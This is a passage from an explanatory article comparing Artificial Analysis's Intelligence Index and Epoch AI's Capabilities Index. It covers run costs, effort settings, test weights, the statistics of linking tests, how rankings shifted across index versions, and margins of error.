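The single judges have less room for favoritism than the panels. On HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience, they mainly decide whether an answer matches the correct one. On GDP.pdf, the judge applies one criterion at a time and isn't shown which model wrote the answer. Artificial Analysis chose GPT-5.6 Luna to check answers after comparing its decisions with people's. In August, it replaced three older graders, from OpenAI, Alibaba and Google, with Luna. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that scores rose slightly and rankings stayed largely the same, although the update also changed a banking test.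 This is some evidence that the choice of grader matters little on these tests, but it doesn't rule out a small advantage for OpenAI's models.

### What a run costs

Running the ten tests then in the index on Claude Opus 4.6 cost $2,486 in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. By June, a run on Claude Fable 5 cost $9,940, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. Part of the increase is due to Fable 5's price per token, which is twice that of Opus 4.6.

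Longer tasks also cost more to run. An agent usually sends the whole record of its work back to the model at every step, so the total input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a 100-step task uses about 5 million input tokens, and a 200-step task uses about 20 million. In v5.0.1, tests that involve many steps of tool use make up 70% of the index.

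GPT-6 Astra's run on v5.0 used 1.68 billion input tokens and 54.3 million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis. At list prices, the output cost about $2,700. The input would have cost $16,800 at full price, or $1,680 if all of it had qualified for OpenAI's 90% discount on repeated text. The run therefore cost between $4,400 and $19,500, probably much closer to the lower figure because most of what an agent sends is repeated.

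Artificial Analysis now emphasizes the average cost per task, which has risen even for models that haven't changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort cost $3.76 per task when it came out on September 1. Later that month, after Artificial Analysis had changed some of the tests, the figure was $7.63, according to *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, an article from the Turkish public broadcaster TRT Haber. On v5.0 of the index it was $13.04, according to IT之家's Chinese news report on the launch, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026). Astra's cost rose from $3.26 to $6.24 between the last two of these versions.

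These averages may not be exactly comparable. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) described the figure as the total cost divided by the number of tasks, but it now describes it as a weighted average. A simple average would be much lower today, because the 3,000 short questions in AA-Omniscience would far outweigh the long projects.

Cost per task varied widely even among the ten models that scored highest when v5.0 came out. GPT-6.1 Terra was the cheapest, at $0.96, and Fable 5.1 was the most expensive. New models can also be cheaper than the ones they replace. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in November that Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less per task.

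Artificial Analysis has to run models again for each new version of the index, and it can't run them all at once. On November 2, five days after v5.0 launched, Raschka's gallery included 87 models with a page on Artificial Analysis's website, but only 15 of them had a v5.0 score. Some pages show an estimate until the company finishes its own tests.

### One model at several levels of effort

A closed model can have a different index score at each effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists five scores for that model on v5.0 of the index: 38 at low effort, 43 at medium, 47 at high, 50 at "xhigh" and 49 at maximum. The low setting cost $4.47 per task and "xhigh" cost $10.85. The maximum setting cost about 20% more than "xhigh" and scored one point lower, a difference small enough to be chance.

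The range is even wider for Claude Opus 5.5, which led the index when v5.0 came out. IT之家 reported that its score rose from 35 at low effort to 58 at maximum effort, while its cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. At low effort, it scored one point below the headline score of Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from the same developer. GPT-6 Astra's headline score of 57 also comes from maximum effort, at which tasks took an average of 22 minutes. At low effort, a task took less than four minutes and cost $1.42.

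Opus 5.5 has a headline score of 58, but its score is much closer to 35 when a customer uses it at low effort to save money. Comparing headline scores makes sense for customers who will pay for the highest settings, but others need to compare scores at a price they are willing to pay.

### Why these weights?

Artificial Analysis set the weights by its own judgment of what matters rather than estimating them from data. It decided that coding should count as much as science and that FrontierCode should count three times as much as GDP.pdf. In June it gave tests of agents a larger share of the index, saying it wanted to emphasize that kind of work. It also gives a good deal of weight to secrecy, since tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of v5.0.

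Artificial Analysis does use outside evidence to set the weights in its separate indices for individual professions. It weights each ability by how often it appears in the profession's real tasks, using a classification of work activities similar to the US government's O*NET database. In the Finance & Accounting Index, for example, AA-Briefcase has a weight of 30%, twice its weight in the main index. An accountant has more reason to trust these weights than an even split between knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge.

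A general index can't be weighted that way, because its readers use models for different jobs. The company acknowledges that its index has limitations and may not suit every use, but is confident that it is "a more useful synthesis comparison between language models than any other ...". That claim is hard to test, since usefulness depends on what a reader wants to know. The stronger argument for a single number is that few people have time to compare dozens of models on nine tests, and without an agreed summary they would be more likely to rely on the results that developers choose to highlight.

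Artificial Analysis also publishes the results for each test in the index. Its *AI Model Evaluations* lists them alongside many tests that don't count toward the index, and marks the ones with private data. These results can show that a model with a lower total is a better choice for some users. When v5.0 came out, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, scored 46 on the index, 12 points behind Opus 5.5. About 3 of those points came from HLE-Diamond, where Kimi scored 37% and Opus 5.5 scored 68%. But Kimi had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67%, so a programmer who mostly works on the command line might reasonably have preferred it.

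## How does Epoch AI put models that took different tests on one scale?

A weighted average such as the Intelligence Index works only if every model has taken every test in it. Artificial Analysis can arrange that for current models by rerunning them when it changes the tests. This is much harder across several years, because developers retire old models and old tests saturate. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which left later models little room to score higher. FrontierMath is too hard for early models, so a weak model and a far weaker one would both score 0%.

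The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models that took different tests on one scale by estimating the difficulty of each test along with the capability of each model. A model that scores 30% on a very hard test can rank above one that scores 90% on an easy test, even if neither has taken the other's test. Ho, Denain and colleagues introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), with funding from Google DeepMind.

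### The formula

The method predicts a model's score on a test from the model's capability and the test's difficulty and slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast scores rise with capability. If all the questions are about equally hard, the slope is steep, because models go from failing most to solving most over a narrow range of capability. A mixture of easy and hard questions gives a gentler slope and separates models over a wider range.

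Suppose that two tests both have a slope of 0.1, and that one has a difficulty of 150 and the other 120. The formula predicts these scores:

| Model's capability | Test of difficulty 150 | Test of difficulty 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50% | 95% |
| 160 | 73% | 98% |
| 170 | 88% | 99% |

On the harder test, each model scores at least 15 points above the next. On the easier test, the top two models are about one point apart. If that test had 200 questions, chance could easily reverse their order.

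The same problem appears when the formula is used in reverse, to infer capability from a score. An increase from 98% to 99% on the easier test raises the implied capability from 159 to 166, while an increase from 73% to 74% on the harder test raises it by only half a point. If a strong model had taken only an easy test, a few mistakes in the answer key could therefore make it look much weaker than it is.

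Epoch AI's software finds the capability that brings a model's predicted scores closest to its actual ones. When a strong model has taken both tests, the result depends mostly on the harder one, because moving the model's capability by ten points barely changes the prediction for the easier test. The easier test is still useful for weak models. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, the index includes saturated tests such as GSM8K and HellaSwag, which extend it further back in time.

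The hardest tests also become less informative as models improve. A calculation with Epoch AI's public code suggests that a score of 50% on the hardest FrontierMath problems would determine a model's ECI to within about 0.75 points, while a score of 95% would determine it only to within about 4 points. Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% on those problems by June 2026.

### Linking the tests

Nobody knows a test's difficulty in advance, so Epoch AI infers it from models that have taken several tests. Suppose one model scores 88% on the easier test above and 27% on the harder one. With slopes of 0.1, its capability must be 20 points above the easier test's difficulty and 10 points below the harder test's, so the two tests are 30 points apart. Suppose another model has taken only the easier test, a third has taken only the harder one, and both scored 50%. Those two models must also be 30 points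 apart, although they have no test in common.

In Epoch AI's 2025 data, LLaMA-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, scored 11% on GSM8K but has no score on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. GPT-5 scored 91% on OTIS Mock AIME but has no score on GSM8K. GPT-4o mini took both tests and scored 91% on GSM8K and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, which shows that the competition problems are much harder. The fit, which also uses data from other models and tests, puts LLaMA-7B at 96, GPT-4o mini at 126 and GPT-5 at 150 on the same scale.

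One shared model isn't enough in practice, because the slopes are unknown too. Ho and colleagues estimated every capability, difficulty and slope together by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covered about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Estimating the 253 unknown values took a few seconds.

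The researchers left out models with fewer than four benchmark results. When they relaxed this rule, most estimates stayed similar, but more models received implausibly high or low ones. Epoch AI applies the same four-benchmark minimum to its public index.

The scores don't determine where the scale begins or how large a point is. The predictions stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every slope. In the paper, Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One unit in the paper equals roughly 24 points on the public scale.

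Epoch AI estimates everything jointly, so adding a test or model can slightly change the ratings of models whose own results haven't changed. A score on the Intelligence Index should stay the same until Artificial Analysis changes the tests or their grading.

### What a score of 174 means

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's scale in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it within a week. The number means little without a comparison. On a test with a slope of 0.1 where GPT-5 would score 50%, a model rated 174 should score about 92%.

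Differences between models are easier to interpret. In theory, a ten-point gain means as much at low scores as at high ones, and the scale has no upper limit. When Epoch AI launched the index in 2025, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. That horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. Ho and colleagues found that the best models were improving by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 points on the public scale. Progress has been faster than they forecast. At that pace, the top score would have risen from GPT-5's 150 in October 2025 to about 164 by November 2026.

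A high ECI doesn't mean a model can do a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two top-rated models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

### How accurate is it?

Ho and colleagues tested the formula by hiding a tenth of the scores at a time and predicting them from a fit to the rest, until they had hidden every score once. The predictions explained about 86% of the variation, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. The formula therefore predicts well which models will do better but often misses an individual score by a wide margin. A version with straight lines instead of the S-curve did equally well, which suggests that the curve's exact shape isn't important.

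The researchers also compared the capability estimates with METR's time horizons, which were not used to fit them. They used about 60% of the models to fit the relationship and the rest to test it. The capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for 18 individual benchmarks. FrontierMath alone explained 97%, but on only about ten models. This comparison is better evidence than the paper's observation that the rankings match users' experience, because readers already expect GPT-5 to rank above o3.

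The estimates put the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 at about 1 unit and the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 at about 0.6, although many people were more impressed by GPT-4 than by GPT-5. Ho and colleagues suggest that people may have noticed GPT-5's improvement less because OpenAI had released several strong models between the two. They also warn that their estimates for the early models are based on few results.

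The choice of tests adds some uncertainty. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, 95% of their estimates of annual progress fell between 0.43 and 0.64 units. The estimated difficulty of a new, hard test is especially uncertain, and probably too high, because almost every model scores near zero on it.

The paper's error bars show how far each model's estimated capability can move before the overall fit becomes 5% worse, which isn't the same as a 95% confidence interval. Epoch AI has also published 90% intervals for the score it expects at each ECI level. It calculates them by repeating the fit on new sets of results drawn at random from the existing ones. These intervals describe the average model at each level, so individual models can fall outside them.

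### Separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity

Epoch AI also publishes versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as the general index. If a model has a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155, its mathematics results are what Epoch AI would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160.

To get a rating in a field, a model needs scores between 5% and 95% on at least two of the field's tests, because scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of its level. The mathematics and software versions of the index use only tests that also count toward the general index. The cybersecurity version also uses other tests, so a model can have a cybersecurity rating without a general one.

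When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, the model had a general ECI of 159, two points below Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Both models scored 161 on the software version of the index. On these scores, a programmer would have had no reason to prefer Fable 5, which cost more.

### Where the results come from

Epoch AI itself ran five of the benchmarks in the paper's data, including FrontierMath and GPQA Diamond, and collected results for the others from outside sources. Those sources often used different harnesses for different models, which can affect the ratings. The index now covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's documentation. It leaves out Elo ratings because the formula requires scores between 0 and 1.

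The outside results come from benchmark creators, independent leaderboards and the developers' own reports. Epoch AI added the developers' reports mainly to cover older benchmarks, and it acknowledges that developers may have chosen the results that made their models look best.

A simple case shows how this would affect a rating. Suppose that a model has taken six tests, each with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, and has scored 65%, 60%, 55%, 45%, 40% and 35%. If the difficulties and slopes stay fixed, the estimate depends only on the average score:

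| Results in the fit | Average score | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|
| All six tests | 50.0% | 150.0 |
| The four best, because the developer left out the other two | 56.3% | 152.5 |
| The four best, plus two other independent tests on which the model scored 50% | 54.2% | 151.7 |
| The four best, plus Epoch AI's own runs of the missing two | 50.0% | 150.0 |

With only its four best results, the model still meets the minimum for a rating, and the formula treats the missing scores as if nobody had run the tests. The 2.5-point error is larger than the gap between Opus 5 and Fable 5 in July, so it could change which of two close models ranks higher.

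Missing results can also hurt developers that publish everything. If developers report a test only when their models do unusually well on it, the fit will underestimate the test's difficulty. A model that gets an ordinary score on the test will then look less capable than it should.

Epoch AI guards against this bias by adding its own runs and results from independent leaderboards, which appear whether or not they are favorable to the model. As the table shows, these results remove the bias only if they cover the tests that the developer left out, though results from other tests still reduce it. The safeguard should work best for recent models that anyone can use. It is weaker for restricted models such as Claude Mythos 5 and for old models whose ratings depend on developers' reports. If those reports made the old models look better than they were, the index would understate how much AI has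 improved since.

Independent testing doesn't correct for a developer training its model to do well on popular tests, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its index can overestimate some models as a result. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models train for these tests more aggressively. If so, the index may understate closed models' lead.

Ho and colleagues looked for signs of both problems. They divided benchmarks created since 2024 into two groups, nine on which at least one of eight major developers had published a score and ten on which none had. They then estimated every model's capability from each group separately. Estimates from the first group were on average 0.12 units higher, or about 3 points on the public scale. Random divisions often produced gaps as large, so the difference wasn't statistically significant.

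The test is only mildly reassuring. Selective reporting or training for the tests would produce a difference in the same direction, and with 19 benchmarks the study could easily have missed a real effect of 2 or 3 points. It also averaged over all the models, so one developer could have gained much more than the others. The study counted a benchmark as used by developers even if only one developer had ever reported it.

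Anthropic uses its own version of the ECI, built from Epoch AI's code and extended with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. This version covers about 300 models, but few results connect Anthropic's private tests to the public ones, so its scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's, even though they look like ECI scores.

### Can one number describe a model?

The formula assumes that a single ability explains a model's results on every test. Suppose one model scores 73% on a coding test and 27% on a mathematics test, and another model does the reverse. If both tests have a difficulty of 150 and the same slope, both models get an ECI of 150, although a customer would find them very different.

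Epoch AI's main defense of using one scale is that models that do well on one kind of test usually do well on others. It compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models that have taken both. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some of this agreement probably arises because a new model beats one from three years earlier at almost everything. The correlation could be much weaker among the latest models, the ones customers are choosing between.

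The models do have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test, and that several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests recognizing places in images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Epoch AI's Greg Burnham had earlier analyzed nearly the same data and found that a second factor, after general ability, helped explain the scores. He used the name "Claudiness" for this factor, which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

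In 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI extended the index to four abilities. They wanted to include people on the scale, and a single number couldn't accommodate them. Most people solve abstract visual puzzles almost perfectly but do little better than chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models do the reverse. In the extended version, each test gives its own weight to each ability:

expected score = g + (1 − g) × logistic(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − difficulty)

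Each θ is one of the model's abilities, each a is the weight the test gives that ability, and g is the score from random guessing, such as 0.25 for questions with four options. Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The extension is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each ability, with their probabilities, instead of a single best estimate.

The researchers named the four abilities after looking at which tests depended on them most:

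- fluid intelligence, from abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI
- scientific knowledge and reasoning, from tests such as GPQA and FrontierMath
- agentic capabilities, from long tasks such as those in SWE-Bench Pro
- "legacy QA", from older question-answering tests

The leading models ranked above every group of people on science, including committees of experts. On the puzzles, they were probably above the average person but below human experts. The four-ability version predicted left-out scores much better than a one-ability version, which is good evidence that a single number loses information.

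The four abilities are less certain. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and test, and their first attempts produced different sets of abilities each time. To get consistent results, they had to assume that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and that new models in a family tend to improve on their predecessors. Even then, four of the ten runs placed some of the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently. In those four runs, the leading models were below the average person on the puzzles. No leading model had taken the tests that define the "legacy QA" ability, so the leading models' ratings on it came mostly from the assumptions.

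Epoch AI's single number needs fewer assumptions and less data, which makes it more stable, but it loses detail. The separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity recover some of that detail for customers with a particular use in mind.

### The ECI and a weighted average compared

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that how tests are divided can affect the ECI. The fit uses each benchmark's overall score, not the answers to individual questions, so MMLU, with about 16,000 questions, counts as one result, and so does a test with 50. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much. In a weighted average, someone has to choose each test's weight openly, and splitting a test doesn't change the total as long as the halves share its weight.

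Artificial Analysis also has more control over its data than Epoch AI does. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, the company runs every test in its indices for individual professions before combining the scores, and it does the same for the Intelligence Index. So a developer can't raise its model's score on these indices by leaving out a bad result. The two companies' methods can rank the same models differently, as they did with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

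| | Epoch Capabilities Index | Weighted average, such as the Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes | One general ability explains most results, and missing results are no worse than published ones | Every model has taken every test, and the chosen weights suit the reader |
| Rewards | Good results on tests that most models find hard | Extra points on the tests with the largest weights |
| Conceals | Which tests a model took, who ran them, and its particular strengths | Its particular strengths, and progress from one version of the index to the next |

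## How much does a model's rank depend on how the index is built?

Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index several times over eight weeks in September and October 2026. As the tests and their weights changed, GPT-6 Astra went from about five points behind Claude Fable 5.1 to seven points ahead. Neither model was replaced by a new one under the same name during that period.

### From five points behind to level in four days

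When OpenAI released Astra on September 3, the index was at v4.1.1. Astra scored 61, the same as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, while Fable 5.1 scored 66. Claude Opus 5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 also scored higher than Astra, so it ranked fourth at best, but it ranked first on Epoch AI's index.

Artificial Analysis introduced v4.2 the next day and v4.3 on September 7. The larger revision, v5.0, followed on October 28.

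| Version | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| v4.1.1 (August) | 61 | 66 | Fable 5.1 ahead by 5 |
| v4.2 (September 4) | 55 | 57 | Fable 5.1 ahead by 2 |
| v4.3 (September 7) | 53 | 53 | Level |
| v5.0 (October 28) | 57 | 50 | Astra ahead by 7 |

Each revision changed what the index measured. The next table gives every test's weight in percent, with a dash where the test didn't count.

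| Test | v4.1.1 | v4.2 | v4.3 | v5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 (office work) | 20 | 10 | 10 | – |
| AA-Briefcase (long business projects) | – | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| τ³-Banking (customer service for a bank) | 14 | 5 | – | – |
| AutomationBench-AA (office workflows) | – | – | 5 | 5 |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | – | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 6 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 16 | 10 | 10, new edition | 10 |
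| SciCode (scientific programming) | 8 | 10 | 10 | – |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | – | – | – | 15 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | – | – | – | 15 |
| CritPt (physics) | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10, hard subset |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 6 | – | – | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12 | 10 | 10 | 10, cleaned-up selection |
| AA-Omniscience (knowledge) | 12 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Share with private questions or answers | about 20 | 40 | 45 | 60 |

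About a third of the index's weight was redistributed between v4.1.1 and v4.2. By v5.0, all nine tests in v4.1.1 had been changed or removed.

On the new edition of Terminal-Bench, Artificial Analysis measured Astra at 59.1% and Fable 5.1 at 52.0%. The test has a weight of 10%, so Astra's lead of 7.1 percentage points is worth 0.71 index points. On GDP.pdf, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured the two models at 33.2% and 26.2%, respectively, under v4.2, so Astra's lead was worth 0.70 index points. The 0.70 is approximate for v4.3, which changed how the test handles large images. By September 9, Astra's GDP.pdf score was 31%.

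Together, these two tests put Astra about 1.4 points ahead of Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 did better on AA-Briefcase and SciCode, and both models ended up with a rounded score of 53. Their unrounded scores could still differ by almost a full point.

The comparison between Astra and Sol is easier to break down, because Artificial Analysis (2026) published more of the differences. Astra went from equal with Sol on v4.1.1 to six points ahead on v4.3. About 2 points of that lead came from its lower hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience (51% against Sol's 92%), and about 2 more came from Terminal-Bench, where it led by 19 points. AA-Briefcase added about 0.7, and AutomationBench-AA, GDP.pdf and accuracy on AA-Omniscience added about 0.4 each. These contributions add up to almost exactly six points.

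Astra's advantage on AA-Omniscience was already worth about 2 points under v4.1.1, but weaker results on other tests cancelled it out. One of those tests was probably GDPval-AA v2, on which Astra was about 45 Elo points below Sol. GDPval-AA v2 had the largest weight in v4.1.1, 20%, and v4.2 halved that weight. So Astra benefited both from new tests it was good at and from smaller weights on old tests it was worse at.

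### Revising an index after a surprising result

Programmers who discussed v4.2 online noticed that it rated Astra above Sol a day after the old version had rated Astra no higher. The old rating had contradicted other benchmarks and the experience of people who had used both models. Some critics accepted that the new version was better but still called it unscientific to adjust a measure because its result looked wrong.

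Their objection holds even if every version of the index is fair. Suppose that two models are equally good and that any reasonable version of the index has a 50% chance of putting either one first. An evaluator expects model A to win and revises the index once, but only if A comes second. A then wins half the time on the first version, and half of the remaining times on the second:

chance that A finishes first = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%

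The evaluator introduces bias by looking for faults in the index only after an unwelcome result, even without rigging either version. One critic suggested that Artificial Analysis commit to revising the index on a fixed schedule, regardless of the latest results.

Artificial Analysis responded that it had planned the changes beforehand. In the v4.2 announcement, it explained that GPQA Diamond was saturated, that it had been working on v5 for months, and that it had "deliberately held back updates" to keep the index stable during major launches. It brought some of the changes forward because models were improving so quickly. It described v4.3 as a continuation of the same plan.

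Good evidence supports part of this. Artificial Analysis reported Claude Opus 5's results on AA-Briefcase in July, and outside companies had created GDP.pdf and AutomationBench before Astra came out, so nobody could have built these tests at the last minute to suit Astra. Most of the new tests also remained in v5.0, which suggests that they were part of a longer plan.

The plan explains less about the timing and the weights. Artificial Analysis had held back earlier updates to avoid disturbing launches, but it released this one the day after Astra's launch. It also chose which of its planned changes to make first. Some of the September weights were not steps toward v5.0. GDP.pdf entered the index at 10% and dropped to 5% seven weeks later, while SciCode rose from 8% to 10% and was then removed. If Artificial Analysis had published the planned tests and weights before Astra's launch, outsiders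 could have checked that Astra's result did not influence them.

The revisions didn't consistently favor OpenAI. Halving the weight of GDP.pdf hurt Astra, which led that test when it joined the index, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first when v5.0 launched. Epoch AI's ranking and Astra's large improvement over Sol on ARC-AGI-3 were also good reasons to suspect that v4.1.1 was missing something and to investigate it. It would have been more cautious to publish scores on the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks.

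### Why did the gap between closed and open models grow?

The launch of v5.0 also changed the apparent distance between closed and open-weight models. According to IT之家, the best open model was 3 points behind the leader on v4.3 and 12 points behind on v5.0. The gap had already moved a good deal that year, sometimes without any change to the index:

| Date | Version | Best closed model | Best open model | Gap |
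|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 16 | v4.1 | 60 | 44 | 16 |
| July 17 | v4.1 | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| September 7 | v4.3 | 53 | 44 | 9 |
| October 28 | v5.0 | 58 | 46 | 12 |

The June figure includes Claude Fable 5, which was offline at the time. The gap to the best available model was 12 points. The gap shrank in July because Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) placed third overall. On September 7, the best open models scored 44, nine points behind Astra and Fable 5.1, according to an archived post in The Code. The gap on v4.3 later fell to the 3 points that IT之家 reported, probably because Moonshot had announced a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

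Kimi K3.1 Pro is also the "open" model in the 12-point gap, but when v5.0 came out, Moonshot had only promised to release its weights by November 4. Among models whose weights were already downloadable, the highest score was 32, shared by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, which would make the gap 26 points. Counting Kimi K3.1 Pro as open therefore made a bigger difference than the change from v4.3 to v5.0.

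IT之家 attributed the wider gap to private tests, arguing that v5.0 removed the score inflation that came from developers optimizing for public questions. This is plausible, since Epoch AI suspects that developers of open-weight models train for popular tests more aggressively. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results fit the explanation in one respect, since the model led all others on the public Terminal-Bench 4.0 but scored only 25.5% on the private FrontierCode 2.0.

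The details of v5.0 don't support this as the main explanation. The private share of the index rose from 45% to 60%, and FrontierCode accounts for the whole increase. FrontierCode has a weight of 15%, so to widen the gap by nine points on its own, it would have needed to show Opus 5.5 ahead of Kimi by 60 percentage points, assuming the two models were level on the tests it replaced. Opus 5.5 would then have scored about 86% on a test where Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7%.

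Some of the largest gaps were on public tests. HLE-Diamond, whose questions come from a long-public exam, accounted for 3.1 points of Opus 5.5's 12-point lead over Kimi. Terminal-Bench-Science accounted for at most 4.4 points, since Kimi scored 34% and the best model, Astra, scored 63%. Together, the two tests could account for more than half of the lead.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model, also did well on FrontierCode, the new private test. It scored 28%, ahead of both Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna (25.2%). Neither of those is its developer's strongest model, so this doesn't show that open models have caught up in coding. But it suggests that open models don't owe their scores mainly to public questions.

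The changed mix of tasks better explains most of the difference. V5.0 gave more weight to long scientific tasks and to careful changes in large programs, and dropped several older tests. It also removed easy questions, which can widen a gap without any change in the models. Suppose two models both solve the 30 problems that Artificial Analysis removed from CritPt, and one solves 16 of the remaining 40 while the other solves eight. This eight-problem gap is 11 percentage points on the full test and 20 on the hard subset.

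The two explanations are hard to separate completely because v5.0 changed several things at once. Developers may have optimized for the old public tests that v5.0 dropped, and they had less time to prepare for a new test such as Terminal-Bench-Science, whether or not it was public. A better experiment would be to write new private tasks that closely match those in an existing public test. If scores dropped more for open models than for closed models on the new tasks, the likely cause would be optimization for the public ones.

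Other measures express the gap in time. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026) describes a report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, that used METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete to estimate the gap at about 4.4 months. Mozilla promotes open models, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's, which was about four months. The same report, using data up to September 1, found a gap of three points on the Intelligence Index. A gap in months is easier to interpret because, unlike a gap in index points, it doesn't grow just because an evaluator has chosen harder questions.

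### What the margin of about one point leaves out

Artificial Analysis estimated its margin of about one point, at 95% confidence, by running every test more than ten times on certain models. The margin therefore covers the variation between repeated runs of the same model on the same tasks.

Running the same test even a hundred times doesn't show how much a model's score depends on the choice of tasks. Readers usually want to know how well a model does physics or programming in general, and a test contains only a sample of that work. A different set of 40 physics problems, equally hard on average, might suit a particular model better or worse than the original 40.

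The numbers of tasks that Artificial Analysis publishes make it possible to estimate how large the effect could be. If a model solves a share p of a test's n tasks, and always succeeds or always fails on any given task, the test's standard error in index points is:

standard error = 100 × weight × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The result is largest when p is 50%. For five of the tests in v5.0, the maximum is:

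| Test | Tasks | Weight | Largest standard error, in index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 15% | 0.90 |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 40 | 10% | 0.79 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 15% | 0.65 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 10% | 0.62 |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 10% | 0.16 |

Independent errors partly cancel out, so they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.90² + 0.79² + 0.65² + 0.62² + 0.16²) ≈ 1.5 points

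A standard error of 1.5 points corresponds to a 95% margin of about ±3 points, three times the published margin. This is an upper limit for these five tests, since few models solve exactly half the tasks on all of them. FrontierCode also gives partial credit, which usually reduces the variation. But the calculation leaves out AA-Briefcase, which has a weight of 15% and only four projects. Its 91 tasks share files and subjects within each project, so they provide less evidence than 91 unrelated tasks would, and a different set of four projects could produce noticeably different ratings.

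Comparing two models is more precise than this suggests, because both attempt the same tasks. If the physics problems happen to be unusually hard, they will probably lower both scores. Suppose model A solves 20 of the 40 problems and model B solves 16. If they had taken separate sets of problems, the standard error of their 10-point difference would be about 11 points, and the lead would mean very little. But if they took the same set, and A solved the same 16 as B plus four more, the standard error would be less than 5 points.

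For the whole index, the size of this benefit depends on the correlation r between the two models' results on individual tasks. If each model has a standard error of 1.5 points, then:

standard error of the difference = 1.5 × √(2 × (1 − r))

If two models' scores are uncorrelated, the standard error of the difference between them is 2.1 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), by Evan Miller of Anthropic, found correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular tests. If the same range applied to v5.0, the standard error would be between 1.2 and 1.8 points, and a lead would have to be about 2.3 to 3.5 points to be distinguishable from chance. Artificial Analysis could calculate a much better figure from its task-by-task results, and publishing it for models ranked next to each other would be more useful than publishing a single margin for the whole index.

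### Diverse tests make unstable rankings

Better sampling wouldn't have prevented what happened to Astra, which did well on some kinds of work and less well on others. Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt studied this problem in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024), comparing a multi-task benchmark to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates.

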